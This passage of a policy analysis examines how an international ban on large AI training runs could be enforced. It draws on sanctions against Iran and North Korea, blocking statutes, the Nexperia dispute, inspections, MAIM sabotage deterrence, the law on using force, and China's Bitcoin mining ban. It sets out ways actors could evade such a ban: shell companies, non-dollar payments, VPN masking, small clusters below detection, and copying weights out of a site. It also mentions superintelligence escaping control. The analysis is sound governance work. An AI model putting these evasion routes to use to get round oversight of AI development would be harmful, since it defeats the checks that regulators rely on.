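Making China close a site it considers vital to its security would be more like weakening its military potential or forcing another major change. Sanctions with either goal have succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and even that rate may be too optimistic here. Across all goals, Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions against hostile states succeeded 19 per cent of the time, and seven of the nine successes involved force or the threat of it. CNAS (2019) suggests that one reason is that a country expecting further conflict with a rival does not want a reputation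 for giving in.

These studies are only a rough guide to sanctions on private companies, because they mostly measure how governments respond. They also count concessions as successes even if they took years to obtain. A state that agreed to stop training a model after two years of sanctions would count as a success, but it might already have the model by then.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran's nuclear programme shows that sanctions can bring a government to negotiate without stopping its work in the meantime. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in operation when the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, and about 19,000 installed by 2013. In 2012 the European Union banned Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

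In 2015 Iran agreed to keep only about 6,100 centrifuges and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. This is probably the strongest evidence that sanctions can limit a dangerous technology, although Iran kept part of the programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran's economy suffered again, but this time the government expanded uranium enrichment. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

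North Korea never accepted a lasting limit on its nuclear weapons. The Security Council imposed sanctions days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. The Council then banned most of the country's main exports, including coal and textiles, and its recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had around 50 nuclear warheads by 2025. The country had also found other sources of money. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

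Sanctions made both programmes more expensive and probably slower. They have time to work against a nuclear programme because it needs materials and equipment for many years. A banned training run at an example site would take only hours or weeks, and its owner could accept heavy losses for that long. Sanctions would do more to prevent the next data centre from being built, since a company that expected to lose access to banks might never raise the money for its chips.

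### Blocking statutes in Europe

A blocking statute forbids companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. The European Union adopted one in 1996 against American laws on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It lets European companies sue for losses that the sanctions cause, and apply for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously harm them.

The statute failed its biggest test in 2018, when the EU extended it to the American sanctions on Iran that President Trump was restoring, but large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a huge gas project there after explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. Losing those banks was a much bigger risk to Total than a fine in France.

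Companies can also hide their reasons for leaving. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, ended its contracts with the Iranian bank Melli in 2018. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, the company must prove otherwise. The court added that judges should consider whether enforcing the contract would cost the company too much.

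Clear cases of the statute changing a company's conduct are rare. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investor was buying it. Austria began proceedings under the statute, and the bank restored the accounts, but only after the United States gave permission.

The statute may have had more effect on US policy than on European companies. It and other European pressure helped persuade the Clinton administration in 1998 to waive sanctions on three companies investing in Iranian gas, including Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company. Hufbauer and colleagues note that the waiver left Iran with access to Western money and oil technology.

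### China's first blocking order

China introduced blocking rules in January 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when it ordered companies to ignore the American sanctions on the five refineries. The previous month, OFAC had listed Hengli, which owned the largest of them. The order applies to Chinese companies and to the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign ones, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

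Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commerce Ministry can warn or fine those who disobey, though the rules do not specify the amount. Chinese companies can also sue for damages under a separate law. In early 2026 the state-controlled energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million. The banks had frozen Haiyue's payment to an oil supplier that OFAC later listed. Both cases were pending when Morrison Foerster wrote.

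Even the Chinese government has been cautious. Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) reports that Beijing had quietly let its largest companies obey American sanctions to protect their access to dollars. Shortly before the order, China's financial regulator advised the largest banks to pause new loans to the refineries, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is accurate, the regulator was urging caution while another part of the government was preparing to forbid banks to comply with the sanctions.

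The order has also not become a routine response. When the United States sanctioned two more Chinese companies in November 2026, this time over Cuba, the Commerce Ministry responded with a protest and a general warning of "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026).

A similar order could make it harder to sanction the third example site. It would bind the operator's Chinese parent and any Chinese bank lending to it. A Malaysian bank with a subsidiary in Shanghai might have to choose between being sued in China and losing its dollar accounts. On the evidence so far, most banks with international business would probably protect their dollar accounts and look for an excuse to drop the customer.

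### Other currencies and new companies

The refineries have kept working mainly by avoiding banks that need dollars. Refiners told S&P Global in May 2026 that payments for Iranian oil usually go through small local banks, in yuan and with high fees. Some Iranian sellers prefer cryptocurrency. Other refiners were setting up new companies and separate bank accounts in case OFAC listed them too. China's independent refineries imported 1.49 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in the first quarter of 2026, 3 per cent more than a year earlier.

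S&P Global's sources expected the listed refineries to continue operating. Deliveries through Shandong's ports had returned to normal even though OFAC had listed three port companies there in 2025. Refineries need a constant supply of oil, so sanctions should hurt them more than they would hurt a data centre. But the refineries also have more protection than a data centre in Malaysia would, because they are in China and have the government's support.

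France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX in 2019 to let exporters and importers settle bills for trade with Iran without sending money across borders. Companies with American business did not want to be seen using it. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

The United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the US financial system in 2012 for dealing with Iran, but China kept using it for Iranian trade for years because the bank had little other foreign business to lose. A government that wanted to keep a banned data centre running could pay the centre's bills through a similar bank.

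The operator could also transfer the site to a newly registered company that was not on any sanctions list. OFAC has dealt with the same tactic in shipping by listing vessels under identification numbers that stay the same when the name or owner changes. OFAC could identify a data centre in a similar way, by its address and the serial numbers of its chips. Banks and suppliers would then know to avoid the site whoever claimed to own it, although the operator could still move the chips.

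## When another state refuses

Courts and banks can pressure a company, but they have much less effect on a government that has decided to protect it. An enforcing state can end up in a dispute with such a government even when it acts only on its own territory, as the Netherlands did in autumn 2025 over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use to run windscreen wipers and open windows. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen, but a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, supplied about 70 per cent of its shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

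On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), his order let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia that might harm the company's future in Europe, while normal production continued. The government suspected its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money and technology abroad.

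Some of Nexperia's board members had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In early October the court suspended Zhang and put almost all the voting rights of the owner, Wingtech, under an independent administrator, as Nexperia later confirmed. According to Just Auto, Wingtech complained that the judges had made their first rulings in a single day without hearing its side.

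China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October (Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). By the end of the month Honda had halved output at its Canadian factory and closed its Mexican one, according to Bloomberg News' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025). At a Bosch plant in Braga, Portugal, about 2,500 of the 3,300 staff had their hours changed or went on unpaid leave, DIGITIMES reports. Honda later estimated that all its chip shortages, including Nexperia's, would reduce its profit by 150 billion yen and its North American sales by 110,000 that financial year, according to SemiMedia.

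Exports resumed after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supplies as a show of goodwill. But the court's measures stayed in force, because the minister had no power over them. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026) reports that the court ordered a full investigation in February.

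The company has since split in practice. The officials appointed by the Dutch court say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and the Chinese business has found its own suppliers. In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to encourage a settlement between the companies (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026), but the companies kept suing. A Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August, and in November Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

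Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reports that the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech on 11 November to stop interfering in Nexperia's business. Wingtech must also withdraw two claims from its Dongguan lawsuit. Most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

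The Dutch government used its own statute at home, and carmakers in Mexico and Canada suffered as a result. If Malaysia closed the third example site, China could similarly block trade that had nothing to do with AI. Members of a ban might therefore need to promise to help any country that suffered retaliation. The case also suggests that a foreign government may find it easier to negotiate the withdrawal of a minister's order than a judge's. But neither order gave the Netherlands control of the plant in Dongguan.

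### Countermeasures and the International Court of Justice

If one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may suspend some of its own obligations in return, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and not involve force.

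In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching Paris-bound passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States thought this violated an aviation agreement, so it ordered Air France to stop some flights to Los Angeles. The two governments then agreed to arbitration, and the arbitrators found the American response proportionate.

Countermeasures would be little use against a country that had never joined an AI ban, because training a model would break no promise it had made. Other states could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to sell it chips. A treaty should make clear that a banned training run by one member injures all the others, since the International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states can take countermeasures.

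A state could also sue at the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides have accepted the court's authority. China, Malaysia and the United States have not accepted it for disputes in general, so a treaty would have to give the court power over disputes about the ban.

Japan had accepted the authority of the International Court of Justice before Australia sued it over whaling. In 2014 the court ordered Japan, by twelve votes to four, to cancel its Antarctic whaling permits. Japan obeyed, but in October 2015, shortly before its whaling ships returned to the Antarctic, it excluded disputes about marine life from its acceptance of the court's authority. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A state that respects the court may therefore obey one judgment but prevent further cases on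 the same subject.

The whaling case took almost four years. The court can issue emergency orders much faster. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine applied, it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia continued the war.

### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council is the only body that could impose an AI ban on countries that had not agreed to one. Its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, bind every UN member. It used this power in 2004 to require all states to pass laws against helping terrorists acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could presumably require laws against large training runs too.

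But any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto such a decision. China could block any measure against the fourth example site, and the United States could protect its own companies in the same way. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed a resolution to do so.

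The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party reported a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although China and Russia argued that this was invalid. An AI treaty could include the same mechanism, but the permanent members would have to agree to it before they knew whom it would be used against.

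### Stopping shipments at sea

States that cannot close a foreign data centre may try to intercept its chips. On the high seas, they normally need permission from the state where a ship is registered before they can search it. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. They had grounds to board because the ship showed no flag, but they found no legal basis for keeping the missiles, and the United States let the delivery go ahead.

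The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative a few months later. More than 100 states have endorsed it, promising to use their existing laws to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The initiative is not based on a treaty and creates no new right to board ships. The United States has therefore signed separate agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, where many shipowners register their vessels. Under the Liberian agreement, American officers can board a suspect ship if Liberia does not answer their request within two hours.

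In October 2003 the German owner of the ship *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory on their way to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. The seizure probably helped persuade it, although secret talks with Britain and the United States had begun in March.

Interception would be harder with AI chips. The initiative does not cover them, China has not endorsed it, and a cargo plane could carry enough chips to exceed MIRI's limit. Interception would also do nothing about chips that had already arrived.

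### Inspection by consent

Arms inspectors depend on the consent of the states they inspect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. Yet no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that they would face a demand in return, or that they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

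Inspections can achieve a lot while the inspected state consents to them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not given up everything, and international investigators concluded that it used sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

Three other governments lost or withdrew the inspectors' access, with different results.

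| Country | How access ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing | For almost four years nobody could check its weapons |
| North Korea | It expelled inspectors in December 2002 | It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 |
| Iran | It reduced access in February 2021 and suspended cooperation in July 2025, after air strikes | Inspectors could not account for its enriched uranium |

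When North Korea expelled inspectors, it gave other states a useful warning that it was about to do something forbidden, and it took nearly four years to test a bomb. An AI developer might need only hours or days to break a ban. A lack of inspections can also lead states to believe that another is cheating when it isn't. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, but without inspections American and British officials convinced themselves that it did, and their countries invaded in 2003.

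MIRI's draft would require a state to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, leaving less time for deception. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who left. But in one example, a site could finish a banned training run in less than 24 hours and send out the weights electronically, so the rule would work best where inspectors were already present.

### Complaints under MIRI's draft

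Article XI of the draft deals with disputes. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the complaining state finds the explanation unconvincing, it can go to the Executive Council, which can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

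The draft requires the Council to be unanimous, which weakens this process by giving the United States and China each a veto, like the one five states hold on the Security Council. If the United States suspected a secret run at the fourth example site, China would have to agree to the inspection and then to the finding against itself.

Article XII avoids the problem by letting members act alone. A member may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. They should be a last resort after measures such as trade restrictions, but a state can skip those measures in an emergency.

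The draft limits this power in several ways. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. That state may not use the threat as an excuse to change a government or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action, but it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

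Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider such attacks anyway, so it is safer to state the rules openly. This is reasonable among members, who would at least know what to expect. But a country that had never agreed to the rules might treat a "measured" attack as the start of a war.

### Whether a coalition can control outsiders

MIRI argues that a ban would not need every country to join. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, outsiders could not make the most advanced chips or rent them from members. The coalition would offer new members access to its computing power and help in paying the costs of monitoring. It would ban imports of outsiders' AI services, and sabotage their projects if necessary. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad, since a few experienced researchers could make a large difference to a small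 programme.

The argument about chips is strong for countries that have few of them but weaker for those that already have many. MIRI expects outsiders' chips to wear out, but at the failure rate Meta reported, most would still work after several years. Algorithms may also improve faster than the hardware decays. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If outsiders kept up that pace for four years, 1,000 H100s could do what would take 81,000 today. Outsiders would probably progress more slowly without the coalition's researchers and chips, but nobody knows by how much.

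MIRI acknowledges that a country outside the ban could also rush to finish before anyone stopped it. Members that doubted they could prevent this might leave and start racing too.

How hard it is to persuade a country to join depends on what it thinks it would give up. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that countries agreed to phase out in 1987. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. The first figure measures sales and the second a company's total value, but the gap is still enormous. However, Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its builders too, so a government that believed this would gain nothing by refusing. A government that thought it could control the system would still have a strong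 reason to stay out.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed close to giving that rival lasting dominance. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return.

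According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the arrangement would be more stable if states agreed on how a dispute could escalate, made their AI facilities more visible to each other, and built data centres away from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side would need to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

Critics doubt that AI projects offer a clear enough line. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI models improve gradually, so rival states might disagree about when one had become intolerable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* applies the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat, and finds that the proposal does not meet them. A numerical ceiling such as 10²⁴ FLOP would be clearer, but states would still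 have to know when a rival had crossed it.

Another objection is that the nuclear comparison fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model of a nuclear first strike. Suppose that victory is worth V, the strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons, retaliation would cost D, and the attempt itself costs I. Attacking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

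If I is 10 and D is 100, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only when victory is worth more than 120. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, victory must be worth more than 1,000. Reliable retaliation therefore makes it safer to wait. Under the model's assumptions, the winner of an AI race would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. The loser would also suffer if the winner's system escaped control, so waiting offers no safety and both sides race.

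This is a good argument against relying on retaliation after a rival has succeeded. But MAIM relies on sabotage before that point, so it depends more on whether a state could detect the project in time and stop it. Both are uncertain, because outside observers may not be able to tell training from ordinary use, and the project's owner could copy its weights elsewhere.

Sabotage might also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some may not have understood the threat. But it notes that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

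In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. Their prediction is plausible, but a threat against China would be much less believable than one against a small country, because China has nuclear weapons and could retaliate.

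A policy of attacking data centres could be disastrous if the evidence were mistaken. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which had supplied much of the country's medicine. American officials said that a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, but they never proved that the factory had produced any. A state could attack a data centre on equally weak evidence. Inspections and a published standard of proof would reduce the risk of a mistake, but a state that feared it had only hours to act might not wait for inspectors or meet the standard.

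### When force is legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force as an exception, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Governments disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force in self-defence. Many accept that it may act when an attack is imminent, and they often cite the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer governments accept preventive force against a danger that may develop later.

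Article XII of MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Its best legal argument is that states might have no chance to defend themselves once a superintelligence existed, so the threat should count as imminent at the last opportunity to prevent it. But training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and if the danger is an accident, nobody intends to attack anyone. Bombing a site for slightly exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP would be especially hard to justify, since dozens of existing models have passed that limit without catastrophe.

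A treaty could not make such an attack on a non-member legal, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and the UN Charter overrides conflicting agreements. The International Court of Justice also advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it in that case would be unlawful. A declared policy of bombing rivals' data centres could therefore violate the Charter before any attack took place.

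The law on cyber sabotage is less settled. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that most cyber operations would probably not count as force, although other rules against interfering in another state would still apply. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly from Israel and the United States, disabled perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Many lawyers think it did count as force, but no state has officially said so. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on to install many more.

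### What bombing nuclear sites achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

The attack removed one possible source of plutonium, but Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the bombing had made Iraq determined to pursue a programme it had been unsure about. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and might have had one if the reactor had survived. Nobody can test either claim. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it ended the programme.

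Bombing worked more clearly in Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran's government said more than 1,000 people died. President Trump declared the main enrichment sites "obliterated", but according to an early American intelligence assessment that journalists obtained, the attacks had set the programme back by only a few months. The director of the CIA said several important sites would take years to rebuild. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

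The estimates differ partly because some measure the time needed to rebuild a whole enrichment plant, while others measure the much shorter time needed to restart a few centrifuges somewhere else. They also depend on whether Iran had saved its enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer check after Iran suspended cooperation.

After attacking a data centre, a state could similarly count the destroyed buildings but would not know whether copies of the weights, the most dangerous product, had survived. The attack might still cause a long delay if the owner could not replace its chips, which are probably harder to make secretly than centrifuges.

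### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Commercial data centres became targets in early 2026, during a new war with Iran. Just Security confirms that Iran attacked data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) identifies the Emirati sites as Amazon's. In mid-March the extent of the damage was still unclear, but some Emirati banks had reported outages.

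Whether Iran could legally attack these countries is separate from whether it could legally choose these targets once a conflict had begun. Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive.

Shared sites make those judgments difficult, because a data centre that trains a military model may also serve banks and hospitals. The purpose is much clearer at the two groups of data centres that Microsoft reserves for the US Defense Department, as The Intercept (2026) reports. Losing a data centre can also cause widespread harm. When one in Strasbourg caught fire in 2021, more than 3.6 million web pages went offline, according to Opinio Juris.

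There is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a training run, so the attacks are only indirect evidence about enforcing a ban. Amazon responded by advising its customers to back up important data and move their work to unaffected regions. An AI developer could do the same and resume its training run wherever it still had enough chips.

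## Keeping the ban in force

An industry that a government has shut down can start up again, sometimes in another country. The closest precedent for an AI ban is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, another kind of computing that uses a lot of electricity. At the time, the worldwide Bitcoin network consumed about as much power as the Netherlands, according to Fortune (2021). Five years later, China is still the third-largest mining country.

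### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Miners run specialised machines that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new bitcoins. Researchers measure the industry by its hashrate, the number of guesses its machines make each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second.

China's share of the world's bitcoin hashrate was falling even before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports a drop from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. Beijing then banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation. Fortune reports that Sichuan province closed 26 sites and that analysts estimated over 70 per cent of the country's capacity went offline in one week of June.

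| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| June 2026 (different method) | 12.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% |

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining moved much of the computing abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 but was back to 194 EH/s by 21 December, almost its level before the ban. Miners had shipped machines to countries with cheap power, above all the United States.

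Kazakhstan was a less reliable refuge. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021, but then the electricity supply began to fail. The government raised taxes on miners and pursued those who had not registered.

### Why the figure fell to zero

The Cambridge figures depend on data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool can see each machine's internet address, which usually indicates the machine's country. In 2021 the four pools covered about 37 per cent of the network.

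A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a machine appear to be somewhere else. The Cambridge researchers found 3 per cent of the world's hashrate in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although they knew of no significant mining in either country.

China's reported share of mining was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The researchers think many miners never stopped, and used foreign VPNs to hide their location when the crackdown was most intense. As they grew more confident, they switched to Chinese services, whose shorter delays cost them less income. If so, the data were least reliable during the months when the ban seemed to have worked completely. A government counting AI data centres soon after a ban could also miss hidden ones.

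The latest estimate, from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, puts China at 12.2 per cent of global hashrate, or about 115 EH/s (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026). Luxor combines pool data with sales of machines and use of its control software (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so a VPN alone is less likely to distort its estimate. Another firm, CryptoQuant, estimated 15 to 20 per cent in November 2025.

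Higher bitcoin prices helped bring the miners back. So did local governments that had built too many data centres and had spare electricity to sell, according to a Reuters investigation in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). China had also never banned making or selling mining machines. The manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024.

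The ban still had a lasting effect. China's share is about a quarter of what it was in April 2021, and Philpot attributes part of the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, a region with plentiful cheap power. But China's 115 EH/s is more than three-quarters of what the whole world had in January 2021. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so a miner can hide more computing in the same space.

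### How far the comparison carries over

A typical 2021 mining machine used about 3 kilowatts and weighed about 15 kilograms. Each machine guesses independently, so it needs only a slow internet connection. An owner could load hundreds onto a lorry, or spread them among farm buildings and small hydroelectric dams. Thousands of AI chips training one model must exchange data constantly over fast links, and they need elaborate cooling and skilled staff. A large training run should therefore be harder to move or hide.

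China also acted alone, so its miners could move to other countries. A worldwide AI ban would close most of those destinations and would control the supply of new chips, which China's mining ban did not restrict.

In other ways, an AI ban would be harder to enforce. Miners must send answers to a public network to earn anything, so anyone can estimate the total hashrate, including that of illegal miners. But a secret training run need not send anything out until it is finished. China's grid can also tolerate some illegal mining, whereas one prohibited training run might produce the model the ban was meant to prevent.

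Governments may exempt themselves, too. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but its hashrate was about 20 per cent higher in June than in March. Philpot explains the rise by saying that the state runs most of the country's mining and enforces the ban against private miners. An AI ban would face the same problem at the fourth example site, which the Chinese state operates.

Former cryptocurrency mines could help someone evade an AI ban because they already have large power connections. Publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot. Inspectors would need to keep former mines on their lists.

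### How quickly algorithms improve

A limit on computation gives less protection each year because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Researchers usually measure this by choosing a level of ability and finding successive models that reached it with less computation. They have few models to compare, and companies often keep their training figures secret. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against treating such a result as real progress.

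The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated a rate of two to six times a year. In early 2026, a researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter gave a personal best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, implies that the computation needed halves every two months.

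If the rate is three times a year, which is near the low end, developers would need only a twenty-seventh of the computation after three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, to keep out the same models. At 40 per cent of full speed, one H100 performs about 1.03 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so 36 chips could reach the new limit in that time, compared with 975 for the original limit.

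| Yearly fall in computation needed | Equivalent limit after three years | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 975 |
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 122 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 36 |
| 10 times | 10²¹ FLOP | 1 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1, in about three hours |

Those 36 chips would fit in five servers and cost about $1.1 million at the 2025 price, compared with $30 million for 975 chips. The 36 chips would use roughly as much power as a dozen mining machines, far too little for the satellite searches described earlier to detect.

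The rule on small clusters would also need to change. MIRI's draft lets owners keep 16 H100s undeclared, and those chips would reach the new limit in 68 days, compared with five years for the original limit. To restore the five-year margin, the threshold would have to fall to 0.6 of an H100, so every H100 would need monitoring.

### Would a ban slow the algorithms down?

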